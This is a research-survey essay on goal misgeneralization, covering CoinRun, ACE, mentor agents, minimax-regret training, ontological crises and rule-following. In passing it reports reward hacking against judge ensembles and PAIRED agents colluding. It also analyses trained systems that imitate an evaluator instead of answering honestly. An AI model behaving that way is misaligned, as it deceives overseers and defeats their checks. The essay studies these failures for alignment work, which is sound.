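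Work on choosing has gone further for systems that pass a network's outputs to fixed logical rules, where the network can misread its inputs and still give the right final answers. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a method that lists the misreadings that fit the data, requests the label that would eliminate the most of them, and repeats. The paper estimates that random labelling needs more labels in proportion to how rare the informative examples are, so it needs ten times as many if only one example in ten can distinguish the misreadings. This estimate is empirical, and the paper gives no worst-case guarantee for its own method. The method also requires a list of the possible misreadings, which nobody has for an ordinary deep network.

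These experiments trained classifiers, and applying the method to an agent would raise further difficulties. The greenhouse robot could have one head that steers it to wilting plants and another that steers it to the heater. If the developers had pictures from the new building, they could label one that shows healthy plants beside the heater, where the heads disagree. But they would need those pictures before the robot worked there, and the situations it meets would depend partly on which head was steering.

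For language models, the sentence-pair task above is a direct but old test. Using several models as judges to score another model's answers is closer to present practice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) considers how such a panel can fail when the judges share an error. It recommends measuring the judges' actual error independently, comparing it with their disagreement, and looking especially at answers where disagreement is low and error is high. Labelling only the answers that the judges dispute would miss these cases.

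## Where could the information that settles a goal come from?

Diversify and Disambiguate uses two kinds of information that the labelled training data lack, namely unlabelled pictures from the setting where the network will be used and a person's labels for a few of them. Researchers have tried similar sources for agents in mazes and platform games. They have also tried to add the missing information during training by searching for levels on which the possible goals lead to different behaviour.

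### Experience without rewards

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied diversification to reinforcement learning, and believed they were the first to do so. Their five-step method is called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They used the game CoinRun, in which agents learn to run to the end of the level because the coin is always there in training.

1. The agent trains in the ordinary way and stores examples of situations that earned a reward and situations that did not. Each example holds the last two images, which show how the character is moving, and a mark for the action it took.
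2. The agent plays 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right, and stores the first 50 steps of each. It receives no rewards there.
3. ACE compares the two collections and produces two reward functions that both match the training rewards. One rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at one image that scores highly under each function and picks the right one. Alternatively, a "prudent" agent skips this step and maximizes the average of the two functions.
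5. The agent trains for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

ACE diversifies the reward rather than the policy. Each candidate reward only has to separate rewarded situations from unrewarded ones, which is a classification problem like the one with cows and camels.

Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

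| Agent | Extra information | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | None | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 50 levels without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE | The same levels and one human choice | 71.70% |

The first agent shows how often a character reaches the coin by accident. Ordinary training added less than 4 points to that rate, perhaps because the agent avoided monsters and lava. The unrewarded levels added about 6 more points, and the person's choice added another 6. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

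The test covered too many levels for the random choice of levels to explain these differences. But Armstrong and colleagues give a single score for each agent, so the effect of another random seed is unknown. The ACE agent, unlike the ordinary agent, also practised on the new levels, but only for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in ordinary training. None of the four agents trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of the missed coins were unreachable.

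The researchers were also reporting on their own company's product. Armstrong was a cofounder and the chief technology officer of Aligned AI. The paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it finds the two reward functions, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

The 50 new levels showed that coins and ends of levels can occur separately. They came without rewards, so they could not show which of the two had earned the reward. According to Fortune (2023), the agent tests which objective best accounts for the new data. In the paper, a person chooses the objective, and Armstrong and colleagues leave having the agent choose to later work.

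One answer from a person is enough to choose between two candidate goals, but "keep moving right" and "reach the end wall" also matched the training rewards. Some inductive bias in ACE must have reduced the possibilities to two, including the one the developers wanted, and nobody outside the company can examine that bias.

The prudent agent doesn't need a person, but it assumes that it can satisfy both readings of its goal together. In CoinRun it usually can, because the coin lies on the way to the end. Suppose the greenhouse robot averages the scores from two readings, "water what wilts" and "water what stands near the heater", and each reading gives 1 for watering a right plant and −1 for a wrong one. In the new building, a wilting plant far from the heater scores 1 on the first reading and −1 on the second, and a healthy plant beside the heater scores the reverse. Both plants average zero,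 so the robot has no reason to water either.

Aligned AI also applied ACE to images in which one cue was much simpler than the other. Every smiling face had a red bar under it, and every frowning face had a blue one. An ordinary network would probably learn only the colour, but the company reported that ACE separated the expression from the bars.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, describe a similar test based on an apocryphal story about a tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather. They fine-tuned a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned to classify by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures, in which tanks and brightness went together less often, to find a second rule. The two pictures on which the rules disagreed most were enough for a person to tell which rule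 detected tanks. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a later paper.

Unlabelled data can sometimes determine which feature a network uses, without a person choosing. In self-training, a network labels new inputs itself and then trains on those labels. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) proves that this can make a network drop a misleading feature when the feature no longer matches the label in the new data. The proof requires clearly separated classes and a first network that is already fairly accurate, so it gives little reason to expect self-training to help an agent that begins by ignoring the coin.

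The new data must also break the pattern. In one test in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), hair colour and gender went together in every unlabelled photograph, just as in the labelled ones. The networks labelled the unlabelled photographs almost perfectly, and self-training hardly changed how well they did on photographs that broke the pattern.

### Asking a mentor

A person or another model might know the intended goal and help the agent while it works. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin at the far right. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places, and it supplied the next move whenever the first agent asked. Human mentors have limited time, so the researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask, keeping the rate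 of requests the same for each.

In their first five methods, the agent asked for help when the probabilities it gave to its possible moves suggested it was unsure. All five did better than playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when it met a coin in the middle of a level. In training, the level had always ended with a reward at the wall, so the unfamiliar situation for the agent was probably a wall without a coin.

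Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector to trigger requests for the mentor's advice when a scene differed from those seen in training. One version examined the image and the other the agent's internal representation of it. The second worked better, but neither did better than asking at random moments. Random requests clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty. The random requests were spread over the whole level, so some of the advice arrived before the agent had missed the coin.

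To find out how much a better rule for asking the mentor for help could gain, the researchers trained two controllers on the levels with moved coins. At each step, a controller decided whether the agent or the mentor would choose the move. Developers could not train this way in practice, because they rarely have access to the later situations. Both controllers far outperformed every other method and even the mentor playing alone.

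| What the controller received | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second controller's requests for help did not depend on the coin. It mostly asked near ledges, where the moved coins often were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This fits the earlier experiment, where making the coin invisible hardly changed an agent's reward.

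The mentor therefore had the information, but the agent could not reliably tell when it needed to ask. If an agent never learned to use a feature, a change in that feature need not make it uncertain. The mentor's help also applied only to single moves and did not change the agent's policy, whereas in ACE one answer changed the reward for all later training.

### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to look for possible problems before the agent encountered them. In training, the cheese appeared within a region in the upper right corner, and the researchers varied the size of that region from run to run. In the test, it could be anywhere.

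After two thirds of the training, they paused, showed GPT-4 text descriptions of 300 of the agent's routes, and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80 per cent of their queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. Following its advice, they built mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 of the agent's routes there. GPT-4 then compared about 1,800 pairs of routes and chose the better one in each. Because it tended to choose whichever route came second, they presented each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it as the agent's reward for the rest of its training, in the original mazes.

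The agent did better in the test than one with the ordinary reward for seven sizes of region, and about equally well for three others. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese and the corner could not be told apart. The agent never returned to the varied mazes, so the new reward could correct it only when an original maze placed the cheese away from the spot it ran to. More generally, an accurate reward can correct a goal only if training includes situations where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior.

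GPT-4 was 77 per cent accurate at judging whether a route reached the cheese, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it could solve only 10 per cent of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise tasks it cannot do.

GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, but the goal came from the researchers, whose prompts both said that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese. The experiment therefore does not test whether a language model could infer from the training record alone that the developers wanted the mouse to reach the cheese and not the corner. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes about routes, but with the same prompt it would still get the goal from the researchers.

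### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

In the method of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an adversary finds the useful levels. Let V(π, θ) be the average reward that policy π earns in level θ. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy for that level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

Ordinary training maximizes V over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the policy learns to keep its highest regret low.

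If the cheese is rarely outside the corner, an agent that always runs there has little regret on average, so ordinary training may converge on this behavior. The adversary would give the agent only mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, and the agent would earn no reward in them.

The guarantee follows quickly if the policy can observe which level it is in. Such a policy could play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including any it meets after training. For ordinary training, the paper proves that if the share of levels that separate the two goals is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best in training pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards. Neither proof involves inductive bias, so the second result does not show how often training produces such a policy.

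The researchers tested the idea in three grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of training levels that separated the goals reached about 10 per cent in the first and third games and about 1 per cent in the second. In the first game, every adversarial method worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest method combined an adversary that edits levels with the true best score for each level. It remained robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

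Developers of a complicated system would not know the true best score, so a practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has reached in the level. In the game with keys and chests, an adversary that edited levels and used this estimate did worse than ordinary training. High scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate understated how useful those levels were.

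An earlier method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores as its estimate of regret. This gives the level designer an incentive to help the second agent, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how PAIRED's agents learned to collude. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their new estimate does better, though they study general performance rather than wrong goals.

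*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem that better estimates of regret would not fix. In some levels, no policy can reduce regret to zero, for example because the agent cannot see something it needs to know. The adversary keeps offering these levels even after the agent has done as well as it can on them, so the agent stops learning even if it could still improve on other levels. With the paper's refined method, the agent continues to learn after that point.

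An adversary can offer only levels that it can reach. When no training level separated the goals, replaying old levels could not help, and editing levels helped only if an edit could create one that did. The researchers also explicitly assume that the reward is correct in levels that separate the goals, though they note that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. The adversary can find these levels, but the information about which goal is intended must come from the reward function.

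### When no feedback separates the goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when training never includes a situation where two goals would lead to different behavior. The paper is about training a system to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers the developers cannot check. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. If the engineer made no mistakes on the training examples, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" fit the labels equally well. The two goals lead to different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

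Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same best policies in every situation available for training. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for the second does very badly by the first. Suppose a training procedure may return any agent that does perfectly in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges substantially from it. Their lemma is that the procedure may then return an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal outside training.

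The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. In training, the best policies for the second goal are also best for the intended one, so this agent does perfectly on the intended goal and the procedure may return it. Outside training, it does very badly on the intended goal in a situation where the two goals diverge. The proof uses only half of the definition of ambiguity, because the best policies for the intended goal need not also be best for the second.

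They derive their result about honesty from this lemma. If the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. A different result covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In that case, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator, because imitation earns more reward than honesty. The training data favour the wrong goal, so this is not a case of underspecification.

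The lemma's strongest assumption is that training may return any agent that performs perfectly. Real training procedures strongly favor some of these agents over others, as their preference for simple cues shows, so the lemma establishes only that the outcome it describes is possible, not how often it occurs. The lemma also requires the goals to match exactly in training, whereas the minimax-regret theorems allow small differences. The two sets of results are compatible because the minimax-regret guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can offer with a correct reward, and a training environment that includes a level separating the goals is no longer ambiguous between them.

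A developer could avoid the lemma's conclusion by using information other than the system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Trinh and colleagues' agent shows one limit of this approach, since its internal state seems to have contained no trace of the coin.

### When the overseers have not decided

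In every experiment so far, the researchers already knew what they wanted (the coin, the cheese or the tank), and the only difficulty was getting that information to the network. Sometimes the overseers don't know what they want. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a post about image tests that Aligned AI released, gives the example of a system trained on data about adults that then encounters a child.

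Suppose the system advises adults, and in training, what they asked for was always what was good for them. The two differ when a child asks for something harmful. If the developers already have a firm view about this case, asking them once will reveal it. But they may have thought only about adults, in which case their past judgements fit both goals, just as the training data do. If they are shown two options, they will probably pick one, but they will be making a new decision, not reporting what they meant. Another developer, or the same one a week later, might decide differently.

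Disagreement among labelers affects how many labels are needed to choose between readings. In Lee and colleagues' formula, that number grows as the gap between the error rates of the two best heads shrinks. Suppose two heads disagree on every case involving a child, and labelers are evenly split on those cases. Each head is then wrong on half of those cases, the gap is zero, and no number of labels is enough. If labelers split 60 to 40, enough labels would identify the majority's reading, but they would not show that the developers had meant it all along.

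The other sources have the same gap. A mentor trained on a reward for advising children passes on the view of whoever wrote that reward. A language model will output a preference, but if its prompt contains no decision about children, that preference comes from the model's earlier training. An adversary may well discover that children are the difficult case, but it cannot calculate regret until someone assigns a reward to each possible piece of advice.

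Friedl and colleagues come closest to this difficulty when they list the limits of their work. They assume that the developers and the system agree on which variables the world contains, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They ask what an honest answer would be when the system's model of the world contains nothing the question refers to. A developer who has never considered children is in a similar position when the system asks what she meant.

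An undecided answer can still be useful if the method allows one. GPT-4 could rate two routes as equally good, but the person who chose between ACE's two images had to pick one. A developer who could reply "neither" or "not settled" would at least show that the goal is still open. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes, as future work, methods that treat the goal as underspecified in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there. Encouraging safe behaviour may be easier than settling the goal, because people who disagree about what a child should be allowed to do may still agree that the system should ask a parent first.

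## Is this the same problem as a goal whose concepts have dissolved?

A developer who has never thought about children can still decide how her system should advise them, because "what the user asks for" and "what is good for the user" both make sense when the user is a child. Sometimes a goal itself stops making sense. Suppose nineteenth-century engineers had told a spacecraft to hold still relative to the ether, the medium in which physicists then believed light travelled. If later engineers replaced the craft's model of physics with relativity, which has no ether, nothing the craft did would count as holding still in the old sense. It could hold still relative to the Sun or the nearest planet, but the first engineers meant neither.

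When the concepts in an agent's goal dissolve, the agent faces what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. An ontology here is a model of what the world contains and which states it can be in. If programmers write an agent's goal in terms of one model and the agent later adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent taught classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal refers to the movement of atoms. After it learns quantum physics, its model may not include atoms. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the human example of someone who bases their life's aims on faith in God and then loses that faith.

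### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. The agent's utility function U gives a number to every state of the old model, and a function φ maps each new state to one old state, or to several with probabilities. The value of a new state x is then U(φ(x)), or the average of U over the old states, weighted by those probabilities, if φ maps x to several.

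The difficulty is choosing φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states, and it should be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly the same. A program searches for φ and a map back, φ⁻¹, so that each model can be used in place of the other. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's prediction, and the two models should also agree on what the agent would see. The program minimizes the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

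In the test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the translation the program found. The last row is an added illustration for an agent whose goal was to stand in the second cell.

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
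|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about evenly | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should go to the new right end, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition. He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might instead stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected. Stopping there would suit an agent whose goal was to be three steps from the left end, which was the right end in the old model.

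De Blanc's requirement that the models match in structure determined the translation, and the old goal did not. The search also began from random values and settled on several different solutions, of which he reports the best of ten. In both respects, the method relies on something like the inductive bias of a training run. He calls it ad hoc, and it covers only small models with a finite number of states, so it cannot yet determine what the temperature-keeping agent should do.

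### Armstrong on concepts that break down

Stuart Armstrong, whose company built the ACE algorithm, treats the same problem more broadly. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, he calls it "model splintering" when the features used to define a goal break down, and he calls extending the goal past that point "concept extrapolation". His standard example is the ether. When physicists gave it up, some of the results they had stated in terms of it still held, but they had to find a new framework and extend the old results to it.

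The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked for a concept that broke. Armstrong named Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, and said they assumed that the speed of light was not constant. Filan thought the constant speed came out of those very equations, and Armstrong moved on to energy and inertial mass. He said the constant speed of light broke those concepts, more than the absence of the ether did, and that there was really only one way to extend them. The example is therefore weaker than it sounds, because energy and inertial mass each had a clear successor.

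Temperature is a better case for Armstrong's purposes, because he gives it two successors: the physicist's quantity, which is the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and how hot something feels. A room can feel hotter on a humid day at the same thermometer reading, so a system told to keep the temperature pleasant would have to follow one or the other. Some concepts have no successor. He thinks that nothing in modern physics continues the ancient Greek elements of air and fire, although the prediction that a stone thrown into a pond will sink has survived.

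Armstrong puts all these cases on one continuum that includes whether a repainted car is still a car. In his formal version, a model is a set of features with a probability distribution over their values, and translations connect one model to another. For example, the gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature. A model of bouncing atoms reproduces these laws statistically if all the atoms are alike, but perhaps not exactly if there are several kinds. He concedes that a framework general enough to cover every such change may be useful only as an aid to thinking.

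### What differs in a trained network

On Armstrong's continuum, CoinRun is near the repainted car. The coin and the right-hand wall both exist in the new levels, and anyone can check whether the agent touched the coin or reached the end. Armstrong and colleagues could write down both candidate rewards exactly. Because both concepts are still intact, the developers can resolve the ambiguity by saying which one they meant.

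| Case | What changes | Do the goal's terms still apply? | What would settle the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves | The levels | Yes | A choice between "coin" and "end" |
| The corridor has a fifth cell | The agent's model | Yes | A choice between "right end" and "three steps from the left" |
| There is no ether | The spacecraft's model | No | Someone has to propose a new goal first |

By this test, de Blanc's corridor is more like CoinRun than like his own atoms example. In all three cases, everything that happened under the old conditions is consistent with more than one way of continuing. But the spacecraft's engineers cannot say which one they had meant, because nothing they had thought distinguished between the candidates.

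A finished network also differs from de Blanc's agent because its weights give an output for every input, whereas his agent cannot evaluate a plan until it has translated its goal. He mentions that an agent can avoid a crisis if its goal is defined entirely on what it perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when its model changes. A network that turns pictures into moves avoids the crisis in this way. He finds the approach unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world, and a signal that the agent receives is only a proxy for it. The CoinRun agent illustrates this concern. Its weights determined its response to every picture, even where the training data left its behaviour open, and it still went past the coin.

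This changes if the system keeps learning. Suppose one part of a robot describes each plant as a list of numbers and another part scores the list. The scoring part gives weight to the seventh number, which rises when a plant wilts. Further training of the first part might turn the seventh number into a measure of leaf temperature, because that helps it predict growth. The scoring part would still return a score, so the robot would carry on without any crisis, but it would now water warm plants. The developers could retrain the scoring part until it agreed with the old scores on all the old cases. But many scoring rules would agree on those cases and disagree on plants unlike them, so the goal would again be underspecified.

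Experiments on agents that keep learning have not yet tested this. Brown and Young found that agents whose training goals had more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. Their model of these agents describes every object by the same ten colours and shapes throughout, so it can show how a feature's value rises or falls, but not what happens when the features themselves change.

Sometimes the concepts that fail are the observer's. The experimenters asked about shape and colour, but the maze agents that found a yellow line by its green component had neither concept. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare such an agent to a listener who hears the note D as C and E played at once. Whether the agent preferred shape or colour had no good answer, even though nothing had dissolved in the mazes or the network, but there was a good answer to which colour component it used.

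### Many rewards for one way of behaving

Even complete knowledge of what an agent would do might not be enough to determine its goal. Researchers met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer people's goals from their actions. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization arises from the same kind of ambiguity.

How large is the ambiguity? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked it out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming unlimited data. The simplest source of it is potential shaping, which earlier researchers had already studied. Give every state s a number Φ(s), with zero for states that end the game, and add

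γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the start, so every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount and the best route stays the best. If Φ is 5 beside an enemy and 0 elsewhere, the new function pays the agent for approaching enemies and charges it for leaving them. An agent that runs to the end as well as possible fits this function and the original equally well.

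A far larger family of reward functions than this fits the behavior of an agent that always acts optimally. For any choice of a number Ψ(s) for each state, a reward function fits if the expected value of the reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the agent's own actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. Skalse and colleagues also show that an agent whose choices are partly random, in a standard way, reveals more, because how often it takes a worse option shows how much worse that option is. Brown and Young's scores for 24 objects depend on this kind of randomness.

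This matters only when the effects of actions change, because every function in the family leads to the same behaviour while the environment stays fixed. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner cannot distinguish between certain rewards in training, then for any choice of values, one of those rewards takes those values under the new conditions wherever an action's effects have changed. In the CoinRun example, while the wall is solid, pressing right against it leaves the agent where it is, so behaviour in training gives no evidence about the reward for ending up on the other side. When the wall becomes permeable, that reward could be anything. The proof requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the current state and the action, this particular freedom disappears.

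Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe any agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For the CoinRun agent, their construction allows all of these descriptions.

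| Supposed goal | Supposed planner | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the end of the level | Chooses good means to its goal | Runs to the end |
| Nothing | Produces this behaviour whatever the goal | Runs to the end |
| Make exactly the moves it makes | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | Runs to the end |
| Stay away from the end | Chooses the worst means to its goal | Runs to the end |

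Watching the agent in more environments would not help, because each row can be extended to fit whatever the agent does there. Preferring simple explanations would not help either. Every explanation has to contain a description of the behaviour in some form, and the second and third rows need little else, so they are among the simplest available. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. The argument is not conclusive, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest.

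Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must supply what they call normative assumptions, such as how rational the agent is, because no observation can. Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization contains some of these assumptions in the prior probabilities it assigns to goals and fixed rules. The test leaves out the possibility that the agent dislikes the end and plans badly, because the researchers did not include planners of that kind.

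### Addition and quaddition

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein presents a more radical form of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic says that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic does not doubt her memory and lets her cite any fact about her mind or behaviour, but asks which of these facts shows that she meant addition.

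Citing a general rule that she learned only moves the question to the words of the rule, which the sceptic can also reinterpret. Kripke also considers and rejects appeals to the simplicity of addition, to a special feeling or mental image, and to the idea that she is in effect a machine that adds. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he presents the argument as it struck him, and he does not endorse it. The argument also reaches further than underspecification. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, objects that most descriptions of it mention only new kinds of cases and so miss an important detail. Kripke's sceptic lets an answer cite any fact there is, whereas underspecification concerns only what the training data leave open.

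The natural reply for a network is that its weights settle the matter. The equivalent reply for a person is that she meant addition because she would have answered 125. Critics raise three difficulties with this dispositional reply.

One difficulty is that people die and their brains are small, so a person has no disposition to give any answer for very large numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass would be fragile even on a distant star that it could never reach, and that someone's disposition to add might extend in the same way. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same glass there, whereas nobody could add the largest numbers without a brain the size of the universe. This difficulty hardly applies to the maze agents. They have no memory, and the number of pictures they could receive is enormous but finite, so the network has an output for every one.

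The difficulty about error is more serious. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If she means by "+" whatever she is disposed to answer, she means a strange function rather than addition and has made no mistake. Similarly, if an agent's goal is whatever its weights make it do, then an agent that runs into an enemy and dies was pursuing its goal. An observer can call the collision a mistake only after deciding that the goal lay beyond the enemy.

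Jared Warren proposes counting only dispositions that are stable and that show in normal situations, when a person is clear-headed. But according to the encyclopedia, someone might mean quaddition and reliably answer wrongly in those situations too, and it seems impossible to describe "normal" in a way that excludes this without assuming what she means. For a trained agent, the proposal fails for a simpler reason. The obvious candidate for its normal situations is the training distribution, where the coin is always at the end, so its behavior there fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

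The remaining difficulty is that a disposition shows what someone will answer, while meaning addition seems to imply that she ought to answer 125. This is less of a problem for a network, because its developers set the standard of correctness. CoinRun's developers meant the agent to get the coin. Where developers have not decided what they want, as with the child who asks for advice, there is no standard either.

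David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which needs an extra clause for large numbers. (Goodman's riddle about predicates such as "grue" has the same structure.) But naturalness would not help us decide between the coin and the end of the level, since both are ordinary things to aim at.

### What did the CoinRun agent want?

One answer is that the agent's goal was always to go right, and moving the coin only revealed this. Two facts support this answer: the weights were the same before and after the researchers moved the coin, and the agent kept moving right even when it could pass through the end wall. But the tests didn't establish that the goal was specifically to go right. Langosco and colleagues call the goal "move right", while Shah and colleagues call it reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues grant that other goals could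 explain the same behaviour, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, and they used the permeable wall to rule out that one. If a level ran from right to left, "go right" and "get away from the start" would require opposite moves. The trained agent would do something definite there, but we can't predict what from the name we give its goal.

Another answer is that the goal was indeterminate until the coin moved. George Wilson proposes something like this for language, where he thinks that what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". It could be true of a system that is still learning, or of developers who make up their minds when a new case arises. For finished weights it confuses the agent with the evidence about it. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, the probability that an agent has goal R, given a path τ, is proportional to

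p(τ | R) × η(R),

where η(R) is how probable the observer thought R in advance. On the training levels, seeking the coin and seeking the end predict the same paths, so the observer's odds never move. Suppose that, with a moved coin, an agent seeking the coin would miss it one time in twenty and an agent seeking the end would miss it half the time (invented figures). One missed coin then multiplies the odds in favour of the end by ten, and two multiply them by a hundred. The observer's uncertainty shrinks quickly, while nothing in the agent changes.

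The third answer, which fits the evidence best, treats "its goal" as a summary of behaviour that can leave some questions open. A good summary is short and predicts a lot, as "it goes to the end and ignores the coin" does. That summary clearly settles whether the agent pursues the coin or the end. But before anyone made the wall permeable, it did not settle whether the agent was seeking the wall or simply moving right, although the weights already determined what the agent would do. For the maze agents that used one colour component, a summary in terms of shape and colour fails however many mazes one adds.

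The objection to this view is that some systems may contain a goal, which a summary of behaviour could get wrong. If an agent predicts outcomes with one part and scores them with another, we can look for its goal in the part that scores. The closest thing to that part in the CoinRun agent is the critic, but its estimates did not match what the policy did at the wall. Looking inside the agent therefore produced a second candidate for its goal and no way to tell which candidate was right.

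## If inductive bias chooses the extension, is the resulting goal arbitrary?

The CoinRun agent's training levels fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, and inductive bias decided between them. It is tempting to call the result arbitrary, but people use that word for at least four different complaints:

- The goal was open, because the training data fitted other goals equally well.
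- The goal was a matter of chance, because another random seed would have produced a different one.
- The goal was incidental, because it depended on a design choice that the developers made for an unrelated reason.
- The goal was unsupported, because neither the developers nor the agent could give a reason for it that they would accept.

The experiments give different answers to these complaints.

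| Behaviour after training | Open? | Chance? | Incidental? | Unsupported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end | Yes | Apparently not, since two teams got the same result | Unclear | Yes |
| Maze agents trained on a yellow line choose a green line or a yellow gem | Yes | Yes | Yes, it depends on how the game encodes colour | Yes |
| Maze agents trained on two goals in turn prefer one of them | Yes | Probably only a little | Yes, it depends on the order of training | Yes |
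| Ships' clerks follow the charter when the charter's crew stops being the cheapest | Yes | Mostly untested | No, the researchers wrote the documents to have this effect | No |

Any finite set of examples leaves something undecided, so underspecification alone is a weak reason to call a goal arbitrary. Chance matters in some cases and hardly at all in others. When agents chose between a green line and a yellow gem, their preference depended on the random seed, but Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers preferred colour whatever their starting weights.

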